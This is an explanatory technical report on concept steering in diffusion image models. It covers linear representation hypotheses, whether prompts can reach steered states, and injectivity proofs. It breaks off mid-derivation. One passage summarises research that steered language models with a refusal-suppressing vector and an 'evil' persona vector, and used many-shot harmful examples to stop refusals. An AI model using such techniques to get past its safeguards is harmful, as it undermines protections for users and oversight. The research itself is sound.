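# Whether internal concept directions in generative image models are all reachable by prompts

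## How a prompt becomes an image, and what "reachable" can mean

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of them, from DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion in 2022 to the leading systems of 2026, work by diffusion, which means they start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. As the network turns the prompt into a picture, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, and researchers can change the picture by changing these vectors instead of the prompt. For example, adding one vector puts a smile on a face, and adding another gives an elephant a cyberpunk style.

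Adding a word to the prompt would often do the same. This raises the questions of whether a model really represents each concept as a straight direction among its vectors, and whether every meaningful direction could also have come from some prompt. The answers depend on which vectors we examine and what counts as reaching a result.

### From words to picture

Software first cuts a prompt, such as "a smiling woman", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tokenizer of T5, a language model that many image generators use, splits about 32% of the words in a standard collection of image captions into more than one token. A text encoder then turns the tokens into the text encoding, a list with one vector per token. Each vector depends on the neighbouring words as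 well as on its own token. In the large T5 encoder used in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers.

Encoders differ from model to model. Early systems used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to *i1*, a study of design choices in text-to-image training (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), later systems adopted T5, and the newest often use general language models. FLUX.1, which comes up often in this literature, takes both the prompt's T5 vectors and a single CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt.

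Some systems rewrite the user's prompt and give the encoder only the rewritten version. The model in *Lens* (2026) has a separate language module, the Reasoner, that expands a vague request into a detailed prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions gives a stronger model that does worse on short prompts, and that rewriting the short prompts makes up for the loss.

The picture itself begins as noise. The seed is the random noise from which a generation starts, an array with every entry drawn from a normal distribution. The denoiser is the network that turns this noise into an image step by step. In training, its makers mix a captioned image x₀ with known noise n,

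xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n,

and adjust the network until its estimate of n, given the noisy image xₜ, the step t and the text encoding c, is as close as possible in squared error. Generation uses the same relation the other way round. With the denoiser's estimate ε(xₜ, t, c) in place of n, the formula yields a guess at the clean image,

(xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε(xₜ, t, c)) / √αₜ,

and the sampling program adds a smaller amount of noise back to this guess to obtain xₜ₋₁. Then it repeats the step. Many models do all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Newer ones, such as the Qwen-Image family in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), train the network to predict a flow from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but the loop is much the same.

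A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over images, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) writes as p(x | c), and the seed selects one image from it. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no new noise during sampling, the seed and text encoding together determine the image. Experimenters can then hold the seed constant, so that any difference between two images must come from the wording or from an edited vector.

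### Where a vector can go in

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given input. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal representation during generation, with the weights unchanged. The methods vary a good deal in how they find the vector, but Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that they share one rule,

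x′ = x + αv,

where v is a fixed vector and the coefficient α sets the strength.

The text encoding is the earliest place to apply this rule. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) add a vector to the encoding of a starting prompt, with the same dimensions as the encoding, and let the denoiser run as usual. The prompt affects the image only through this encoding, so a change here affects everything downstream.

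Inside the denoiser, where a concept direction can be located depends on the architecture. Older denoisers are U-Nets, whose layers shrink the image to a coarse grid and then expand it again, while skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) proposed editing images through the activations at the narrowest layer, and named them h-space. In the U-Net that *CASL* (2026) examines, this layer is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, or 32,768 numbers at every denoising step.

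Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, give the standard illustration. They subtracted the h-space activations of a non-smiling face from those of a smiling one and added a fifth of the difference to a third face, which made it smile. Their model had no text input. They also found that h-space has limits. When they swapped these activations between two generations and kept the noise constant, high-level features such as gender transferred but backgrounds did not. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, connects this with the skip connections, which let information bypass the narrow layer, and reports that no single layer in the diffusion models she tested determines the whole image. Structure, content and surface detail depend on different layers, and these layers vary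 between models.

Newer denoisers are diffusion transformers. They treat the image as a sequence of patches with one vector each, and every block of the network adds an update to those vectors:

Hˡ⁺¹ = Hˡ + B(Hˡ, c).

The running sum H is the residual stream. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks that keep separate streams for text and image, which interact through attention, followed by 38 blocks that process both together. For a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture, the image stream holds 4,096 patches of 3,072 numbers each, about 12.6 million in all. Butt and colleagues add their vectors to the image stream. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adds vectors to the text stream and shows that it matters exactly where they are added. When one prompt's state is being turned into another's, correcting a block's output removes the whole difference between them, while correcting only the block's update leaves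 any difference they had on entering the block.

### Computing a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector which, added to an activation or a text encoding, makes a concept more present in the image. The commonest recipe takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", records the activations for both, and averages the differences:

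v = (1/n) · Σ (x⁺ − x⁻).

Konovalova and colleagues use 20 such pairs for an object and 135 for nudity, which they want to suppress. They average the pairs to cancel out what is specific to any one of them.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that three pairs gave these invented values:

| Subject | Plain prompt | With "smiling" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
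| a man | (4, 1) | (7, 1) | (3, 0) |
| a child | (2, 4) | (3, 6) | (1, 2) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 1). If the prompt "a nurse" produces the activation (2, 3), steering with α = 1 moves it to (4, 4), with α = ½ to (3, 3.5), and with α = −1, which should remove a smile, to (0, 2). Konovalova and colleagues also rescale each vector to length 1, so that only α determines how far the activation moves. They compute the vector at the first denoising step and reuse it at all the others, which in their tests worked as well as using a separate vector for each step. *CASteer* (2025), which intervenes where a U-Net takes in the text, computes a separate vector for every layer and step.

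Other methods need no pairs of prompts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues start from images of the target and search for the vector that best helps the frozen denoiser predict the noise in those images. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model, and *CASL* applies the method to h-space. A direction computed from paired prompts can be named after the contrast somebody wrote into them, but somebody has to look at what a dictionary direction does before naming it.

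### Several hypotheses under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model encodes each high-level concept as a direction in its space of internal vectors. It grew out of work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They object that many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis without testing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Four members of the family matter for image models, and they differ in ways the toy numbers above illustrate.

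The mildest is linear separability, which means that a linear classifier can detect whether the concept is present. In the example, 5a + 4b, computed from an activation (a, b), is 13, 24 and 26 for the plain prompts and 27, 39 and 39 for the smiling ones, so a threshold of 26.5 classifies all six correctly.

Yet there is no constant direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines a constant direction as a vector v such that, for every pair of inputs that differ only in the concept, the difference between their vectors is a multiple of v. In the table, (3, 0) and (1, 2) point in different directions, so v = (2, 1) is only their average.

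Additivity is a stricter condition, which requires the difference to be the same vector v, with the same length, each time. Vectors for several concepts can then be summed, so "a smiling woman with glasses" is the vector for a woman plus the vectors for a smile and glasses. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in a similar way, with each layer holding a weighted sum of feature vectors. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah argues that the essential properties are that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. On that view, a feature can span several dimensions and still count as linear if it has these properties.

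The last version is linear traversability, which requires a concept's intermediate degrees to lie on the straight line between its two extremes. "A slightly smiling woman" would have to fall between (1, 2) and (3, 3), for instance at (2, 2.5); an activation of (1.2, 3.4) would mean that the path bends. Butt and colleagues distinguish this from being linearly identifiable. Their example comes from language models, where each day of the week has its own recognisable direction but the seven together form a circle. When the path bends, steering in a straight line can connect the two endpoints correctly and still be wrong everywhere in between.

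Showing that one version holds does not show that the next does, and even a single version can hold in one place and fail in another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether 46 vision encoders, networks that analyse pictures rather than generate them, represent the step from "two" to "three" as a consistent direction. Every model did so within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, but the direction carried over between kinds in only 47% of the comparisons. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. They also distinguish between a concept being decodable from an activation and the rest of the network using it, which writers often conflate. A classifier can establish only that the concept is decodable, while steering gives evidence about use because it involves changing the vector and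 observing the output.

### What it takes for a prompt to reach something

In the earlier example, steering moved the nurse to (4, 4). If the prompt "a smiling nurse" produces (4.3, 3.6), whether it has reached the steered result depends on how we define "reached."

Exact reachability means that some prompt produces exactly the same internal state as the steered model has. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether this is possible for language models in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. It seems unlikely, because there are uncountably many vectors but only countably many prompts. For an image model, the definition must also specify which internal state has to match. Two runs with the same seed and the same complete text encoding produce the same image, but two runs that match only in h-space may still produce different images, as the swapped faces with their unswapped backgrounds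 show.

Perhaps a prompt only needs to reach a nearby state. The two nurses are only 0.5 apart, a little over a fifth of the length of the smile vector, but distance alone is a poor guide to how much the image will change, because a denoiser may respond sharply to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. Spingarn and colleagues give an example of a large change that had little effect. They replaced each word's vector in the text encoding with an average of the vectors that word had received, at the same position, in unrelated sentences. The averages carry no information about the rest of the prompt, yet three diffusion transformers used them to produce pictures that an AI judge rated on a par with those from the true encoding.

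Reachability can also be defined by comparing images instead of internal states. A direction would then count as reachable only if a prompt produced the same distribution of images over all seeds as the steered model. This is a stricter test than the one Spingarn and colleagues ran, which compared quality and faithfulness to the prompt. For example, "a smiling nurse" might add bright hospital corridors along with the smile, while the steered model adds the smile but keeps the settings that "a nurse" had before. The two distributions would then differ even though the nurses smile in both.

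Most users would be satisfied if the image showed the concept they wanted, such as a smiling nurse. This is concept reachability, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measure as the share of images made by a given method that show the wanted concepts. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also defines reachability by what the picture shows. It calls an outcome reachable if some input leads to a picture with a chosen measured property, such as a certain number of cars. For properties on a continuous scale, it allows a margin of error in the property itself, not in any vector inside the model.

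For steering in the text encoding, meeting a stricter standard means meeting the looser ones too. A prompt with the same encoding as the steered one gives the same range of images, and therefore shows the concept as often as steering does. None of the reverse inferences holds, so a proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the smile.

The number of prompts that have failed matters just as much. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues show pictures in which Stable Diffusion missed what the prompt asked for, among them "an image of a person walking left". Such a failure is evidence only against the obvious wording. "A man in profile, striding towards the left edge of the frame" might still work, as might some odd string of words that nobody would think of. One working prompt proves that a concept is reachable, but proving that it is unreachable would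 require ruling out every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens already allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens, which is far too many to try one by one.

The main theorem in *GenCtrl* gives a number of random prompts sufficient to find, with a chosen confidence, every outcome above a chosen frequency. For ten possible outcomes, 104 prompts are enough to find all those that occur at least 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. An outcome that does not appear is therefore probably rare under the prompts sampled, but an unusual prompt could still produce it every time. Where a module such as the Reasoner in *Lens* rewrites the request, the user may not be able to submit that prompt to the encoder.

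### Points and directions

So far we have asked whether prompts can reach a point, meaning one steered state or the pictures that come from it. A direction is a rule for moving from any starting state, at any strength, and the result can match a prompt's state from one starting state but miss from others. In the toy example, adding the vector (2, 1) moves "a woman" from (1, 2) to (3, 3), exactly the state of "a smiling woman". Adding it to "a man" gives (6, 2), which is about 1.4 away from the state of "a smiling man" at (7, 1).

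Subtracting the state of any prompt from that of any other gives a vector that leads exactly from the first to the second, even if the prompts are "a woman" and "a red bicycle in the rain". A single match is therefore easy to get, and it doesn't show what the vector does to other prompts, such as "a nurse". For a direction to be reachable in an interesting sense, some regular change of wording, such as adding "smiling", should have the same effect on the picture as the vector does across many starting prompts. That could be true even if prompts can't produce almost any of the individual steered states. Matching the vector's strength is also difficult, because α varies continuously and English has only so many steps between a faint smile and a broad grin.

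It only makes sense to ask whether a prompt can reach a direction if that direction makes a consistent and recognisable change from one image to the next. Haas and colleagues moved h-space activations along random directions and saw only minor changes at small strengths and rapidly degrading images at larger ones, so there was nothing for a prompt to express. The question is hardest to answer for directions that nobody derived from words.

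## What can be proved about states that no prompt produces

Exact reachability is such a strict standard that a mathematical proof can rule it out. Mishra and colleagues prove that, in language models, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered state. The proof doesn't cover image models as it stands, but most of its steps have counterparts there. Examining these steps shows what the result depends on and how little it implies about pictures.

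### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The argument builds on a result about ordinary, unsteered models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give a language model two different states. They study decoder-only transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Let θ stand for all the weights of the model and r(s; θ) for the vector it computes at the last token of a prompt s. For two prompts s and s′, the squared distance

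h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero exactly when the two states coincide.

Every part of such a network is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 well-known models, and all are real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. So if one choice of weights separates the two prompts, almost all choices do. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can construct such a choice by switching off everything except the initial word vectors, which already differ. If they differ only earlier, we can set one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, to carry the first differing token to the end.

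Developers start training from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, so the probability that the weights start in a given set of measure zero is zero. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map. The step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into a set of measure zero, so the probability is still zero when training ends.

Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs closer than 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

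### Adding the vector

Steering puts a vector v into the comparison. The quantity that has to be zero for a match is now

g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + v)‖²,

where s is the prompt that somebody steers and s′ is a candidate for producing the same state without steering. Mishra and colleagues treat three kinds of vector.

The simplest proof concerns a vector drawn at random from a continuous space. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they are countable, meaning they could all be put in a numbered list. The states they produce are therefore countable too, and the random vector has zero probability of matching any of them.

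The most common steering vector, the mean difference between two sets of prompts, is computed from the same weights as the states themselves, so it is not random. It is a finite sum of states, each real-analytic in θ, so g is real-analytic too. It is then enough to find one choice of weights for which the steered state differs from s′. Mishra and colleagues construct one, provided that each set has at least two prompts, the prompts are not all the same length, and no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. The probability of matching each candidate s′ is therefore zero, and because there are countably many candidates, the probability of matching any of them is also zero.

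The condition about two prompts excludes vectors taken from a single pair, because adding such a vector to one prompt's state gives exactly the other's. The condition about shared tokens matters more for image work, where researchers often use prompt templates. "A woman", "a man" and "a child" all begin with the same token, so the proof as written doesn't apply to them, although nothing suggests that its conclusion fails.

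An adversary can force a match at one token by setting v to r(s′; θ) − r(s; θ). Mishra and colleagues show that the two runs then almost surely separate at the next token, so matching one token doesn't reproduce the whole sequence.

### Searching for the missing prompt

The theorem implies that a search for the prompt will fail, and Mishra and colleagues tried such a search on three small language models of up to about a billion parameters. They used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its states. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered ordinary prompts from their states, and the distance between the observed state and the one the right token gave was close to zero.

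The team then steered the models with two vectors, one that suppresses refusals of harmful requests and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt failed at the first token for every model and all ten prompts tested with each vector. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and that prompt produced ordinary, unsteered answers. So steering had moved the state away from its own prompt's state without bringing it close to any other prompt's.

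This search assumes that the candidate has as many tokens as the original prompt. To relax this assumption, the team put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distance to the steered states was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. Even so, with 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. In the other models the distance rose only slightly, but again no set of examples brought the states close to a match.

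Neither search could cover all prompts, so the general claim rests on the proof. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, which puts all states on a finite grid where states could in principle coincide. Mishra and colleagues still got the same results after rounding a model's weights to four bits. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded weights, the smallest distance between prompts grew.

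### What carries over to image models

The results for language models carry over almost directly to steering in the text encoding. The encoding depends only on the prompt, not on the seed, so prompts produce only countably many encodings. Adding a random vector to one of them almost surely gives an encoding that no prompt produces. The result for mean-difference vectors needs the theorem about distinct prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved only for decoder-only language models. They call extending it to multimodal systems an open problem. FLUX.2 comes closest to the case they proved, because it takes its text encoding from a decoder-only language model.

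The result about adversarial vectors does not apply when the steering vector has the same dimensions as the whole encoding, as in the experiments of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues. Such a vector can hold a separate correction for every token, so it can turn one prompt's entire encoding into another's. The theorem also does not cover learned pseudo-words, because their vectors vary continuously and so are uncountable.

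Inside the denoiser, the seed matters. With a fixed seed and a deterministic sampler, each prompt gives one state at each layer and step. The reached states are countable, and the argument about random vectors works as before. If the noise can be any array of real numbers, even a single prompt gives uncountably many states. The argument then depends on the number of dimensions, as a comparison of two cases shows:

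- For a 1024 × 1024 picture, the image stream of FLUX.1 holds 12.6 million numbers, while the noise has fewer than the picture's 3.1 million pixel values. A smooth function of 3.1 million numbers can't fill any region of a 12.6-million-dimensional space, so a vector drawn at random over the whole stream still almost surely leads to an unreachable state.
- A U-Net that works directly on 256 × 256 colour pixels starts from 196,608 noise values. If its h-space has 32,768 numbers, the reached states may fill whole regions, and a steered state may well lie in one of them.

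The seed is usually a whole number from which the software computes the noise, so the reachable states are countable. The continuous case matters when someone supplies the noise array directly.

When the noise can be chosen this freely, every picture is reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that many network blocks normalise their input first, and so compute g(x) = x + f(N(x)), where the normalised vector N(x) has limited length. To obtain a chosen output y, one needs an x that equals y − f(N(x)). This expression always lies within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it maps some point of the ball to itself, and that point is the required input. A deterministic sampler repeats steps of this form, so for any image there is some noise from which the model generates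 it.

Their theorem requires only that f is continuous, so it also holds with the prompt fixed. Some noise array makes the prompt "a nurse" produce a red bicycle, although random sampling might never find it. Some combination of prompt and noise can therefore give the steered picture, so the useful question is how often a prompt gives such pictures. The noise also matters when reconstructing a particular image. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a recovered prompt is not enough for a faithful copy, and recovers the noise as well.

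### How many directions prompts can cover

The theorem would hold even if every steered state were very close to a state that some prompt produces, because exact matches between continuous quantities are so rare. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. The following counting calculation, which is original to this report, gives a rough idea of what to expect.

The CLIP text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Its input has 77 positions, two of which hold the markers for the start and end of the prompt. The other 75 allow 49,408⁷⁵, or about 10³⁵², different prompts, and so about 10⁷⁰⁴ ordered pairs of prompts. Each pair gives one direction, from the encoding of the first prompt to that of the second.

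The encoding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. Suppose that a pair counts as matching a direction if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.9, which means an angle of no more than 26 degrees. In n dimensions, the directions that close to a given one make up less than

(1 − 0.9²)^((n − 1)/2) ≈ 0.436^(n − 1)

of all directions. For n = 59,136 this is about 10⁻²¹³²⁵, so covering every direction would take more than 10²¹⁰⁰⁰ pairs. The 10⁷⁰⁴ available pairs cover less than one part in 10²⁰⁶⁰⁰. Almost every direction in the encoding is thus far from anything that a change of prompt produces, even with a generous tolerance.

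But almost every direction in the encoding may also be meaningless. The random directions that Haas and colleagues tried in h-space only degraded the image, and it doesn't matter whether a prompt can produce directions like those. If the meaningful directions all lie in a smaller flat subspace, the number of directions needed to cover them depends only on that subspace's dimension. That number falls to 10⁷⁰⁴ at about 1,950 dimensions, or 3.3% of the encoding. Below that, there are enough prompt pairs, so counting can't rule out that prompts reach every meaningful direction. For example, the directions that change only one token's vector span 768 dimensions, and fewer than 10³⁰⁰ evenly spread directions would cover them all. Prompt pairs are not evenly spread, so they may still fail to cover the subspace, but a shortage of prompts wouldn't be the reason.

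### How much of the space matters

The measurements so far don't show whether the meaningful directions span more or fewer than 1,950 dimensions. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models*, encoded 160,000 image captions with CLIP and found that 13,000 of the 59,136 dimensions held more than 99.9% of the variation. If every direction among those 13,000 dimensions were meaningful, prompts would miss nearly all of them, since covering them would take more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ pairs. But 13,000 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because the team chose it to lose almost none of the variation. Far fewer dimensions may hold most of it.

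Other studies estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which points vary locally, and get much lower figures. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) found between 4 and 32 dimensions in the 768-dimensional sentence encodings of variations that language models wrote of a given text. Nikolaou and colleagues found about 16 to 21 in the small version of GPT-2, across 1,000 ways of adding one token to a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, more obscure prompts give hidden activations of higher intrinsic dimension, according to *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023). These figures don't show that the number of meaningful directions is below the limit of 1,950, because a set of points can span many more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension if it is curved. A winding curve, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of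 one but can pass through thousands of dimensions of the surrounding space.

A more direct approach is to test which parts of the text encoding the image network uses. The averaged encodings of Spingarn and colleagues keep each word's meaning and position but none of its context. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, FLUX.1 scored 70.7 with the averages and 70.4 with the true encoding, while Stable Diffusion 3 scored 63.9 and 66.0. Word order matters somewhat, since the share of GenEval comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the true encoding rose from 26% to 41% when the averages for FLUX.1 also left out position. FLUX.2 relied more on context. It scored 71.3 with the averages and 82.3 with the true encoding, mainly because the averages made it worse at handling two objects and at matching attributes to the right object. All three models did badly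 when the prompt asked for written text in the picture.

For these models, the cosine over the full encoding is a poor measure of whether two directions have the same effect. But the scores don't determine the missing dimension count, because the averaged vectors of tens of thousands of words may still span every direction that a token's vector can take.

The finding also fails for the older models to which the CLIP calculation applies most directly. With averaged encodings, the judge rated pictures from two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, as no worse than the originals in only 0.2% and 4% of cases respectively. To test whether the encoder or the image network was responsible, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on pictures of coloured shapes, using the same T5 encoder for both. The transformer's pictures were no worse in 68% of cases and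 the U-Net's in 26%, which suggests that the image network was responsible. An older U-Net may therefore respond to parts of the encoding that a newer transformer ignores.

### A sum of prompt differences need not match any one of them

Combining prompt differences can produce a direction that no single prompt difference gives. In the earlier toy example, smiling changed the state of "a woman" by (2, 1) and that of "a child" by (1, 2). A third of each change adds up to (1, 1), and none of the 30 ordered pairs among the example's six prompts gives this direction.

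The same thing happens with a mean-difference vector in a space of many dimensions. Suppose that each of 20 prompt pairs gives a difference with two parts of equal length, one common to all pairs and one specific to that pair, and that all these parts are orthogonal. Averaging keeps the common part and mostly cancels the rest. The mean then has a cosine of only 0.72 with each of the 20 differences, so it matches none of them by the 0.9 standard, even though it is closer in direction to the common part than any of them is.

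Any 59,136 linearly independent prompt differences can be combined in a weighted sum to give every vector in a space of 59,136 dimensions, including the meaningless ones. Showing that a direction is a combination of "smiling", "watercolour" and a hundred other changes of wording therefore doesn't show that a prompt can produce it. The weights may be fractional or negative, and a prompt can't specify exactly 0.37 of a smile minus 0.12 of a watercolour. Even a prompt containing all the right words might not have the sum as its encoding, because the encoder changes each word's vector depending on the words around it.

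### The same result from a different state

None of this rules out a prompt that produces the same picture as steering. In language models, different internal states often lead to the same output. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia in front of the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models' next word was "dog" every time, yet no two final states were identical. Mishra and colleagues gave a model text that it had written under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its internal states still differed from the steered ones.

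One explanation is that an attention head computes a weighted average over tokens, so different contributions can produce the same total. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares adding a token to a prompt with steering an existing token. If the existing and added tokens have weights a and b in the average and contribute the vectors u and w, together they supply au + bw. A single token with weight a + b that contributes (au + bw)/(a + b) supplies the same total. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector turns the existing token into this single token, provided that steering can change the token's weight without changing the vector it contributes. The head's output is then the same in both cases, although it reads a different list of tokens.

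The match is exact only for certain states of the attending token, and the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from those states. The match is also harder to maintain when the prompt adds several tokens. Zhu and Zhu proved this result for attention within one layer of a language model and did not try to extend it to a whole network, where later layers would also have to match.

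## Evidence that image generators encode concepts as straight directions

Only experiments can settle whether a concept such as "smiling" has its own direction in a trained model. Before text-to-image diffusion models existed, researchers looked for such directions in face generators that took no text.

### Face attributes in GANs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture in a single pass. Developers train it against a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. In 2020, Shen, Gu and colleagues studied a GAN that draws faces (*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*). They assumed that, for any yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary separates the codes of faces that have it from the codes of faces that lack it. The attribute's direction is then the unit vector n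 perpendicular to the boundary, and adding a multiple of n to a code z, which gives z + αn, should change the attribute.

They trained a linear classifier for each of five attributes and measured its accuracy on 6,000 clear-cut faces and on 480,000 random ones:

| Accuracy (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut faces | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
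| Random faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The lower accuracy on random faces may mean that the boundary is not quite flat. But many random faces are also borderline cases, such as half-smiles, for which a yes-or-no label is doubtful.

The edits are better evidence because they show that the generator uses the direction. Moving a code along n gradually changed each attribute both ways, and turned faces further into profile than in most training photographs. The edits failed about 5 units from the boundary, where the picture no longer looked like the same person. But fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the straight direction works across almost all the region the model normally uses.

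A direction can be straight without being pure. The directions for eyeglasses and age have a cosine of 0.38, probably because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. Moving 3 units along the eyeglasses direction therefore also moves a face about 1.1 units along the age direction. Shen and colleagues removed the overlap by replacing n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂,

which is perpendicular to n₂. With the corrected direction, they could add glasses without ageing the face.

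### The same search in h-space

A diffusion model has no single latent code, only a noisy picture that changes at every step, and editing that picture directly tends to distort the result. Kwon and colleagues therefore looked for directions in h-space. Their denoisers, which drew faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, took no text. Words entered through CLIP. To find a shift for "smiling", the team minimised

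1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT),

where ΔT is the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and ΔI is the difference between its vectors for the edited and the original picture. A second term penalised unnecessary changes to the picture.

Kwon and colleagues report that one shift has the same effect on different pictures, that scaling it scales the effect, and that adding shifts for several attributes combines their effects in the picture. The shift also stays roughly the same from one denoising step to the next. They trained one shift only to add smiles, and applying its negative removed them.

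They also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole network for each attribute. Respondents chose the h-space edit as more natural in 88% of answers for attributes common in the training photographs, and in 60% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. The h-space edits came from a small auxiliary network that computed a new shift for each picture and step, so we can learn little from the survey about whether one fixed vector works for every face.

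Kwon and colleagues found that a shift fitted to make one face smile also made other faces smile, whereas a shift fitted to the denoiser's noise estimate distorted them. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) averaged each shift from its own method over 20 pictures, and then over the denoising steps as well. On a real photograph, both averages had almost the same effect as the original shift, although the evidence is only two example edits.

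Kwon and colleagues also changed the sampling program, which might have caused the effect. Each denoising step uses the noise estimate twice, once to guess the clean picture and once to add noise back. They proved that a change to the estimate nearly cancels out if it is made in both uses, so they changed it only for the guess. Haas and colleagues left the sampling program alone and adjusted the length of the vector instead. Their edits looked very similar, so the directions don't depend on the change to the sampling program.

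A constant direction can keep its meaning across denoising steps even though the activations we add it to change. *SCALEX* (2025) describes raw h-space activations as noisy and highly dependent on the step, with early steps affecting coarse attributes and later steps affecting fine detail.

### Why concepts might add: Concept Algebra

The evidence so far consists of images that changed as intended. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why concepts should add, and states the condition under which they do.

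They represent a prompt by its score,

s(y) = ∇ log p(y | prompt),

where y is a picture. The score is the change to y that most rapidly makes it more probable given the prompt. A denoiser's noise estimate equals the score of the noisy picture up to a factor that depends only on the step, so any diffusion model already computes it.

The theory also represents each prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. "A person" leaves the person's sex open, for example, while "a woman" fixes it. Some distributions don't correspond to any prompt, so the theory can describe vectors that no prompt produces.

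Now take two concepts, such as style, with value z, and subject, with value w. Wang and colleagues call the picture causally separable with respect to them if it divides into a part that depends only on the style, a part that depends only on the subject, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the picture is then a product,

p(y | z, w) = p(y₁ | z) · p(y₂ | w) · r(y),

where y₁ is the style part, y₂ the subject part, and r(y) contains everything that neither concept affects. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient leaves it a sum:

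s(y | z, w) = s₁(y | z) + s₂(y | w) + s₀(y).

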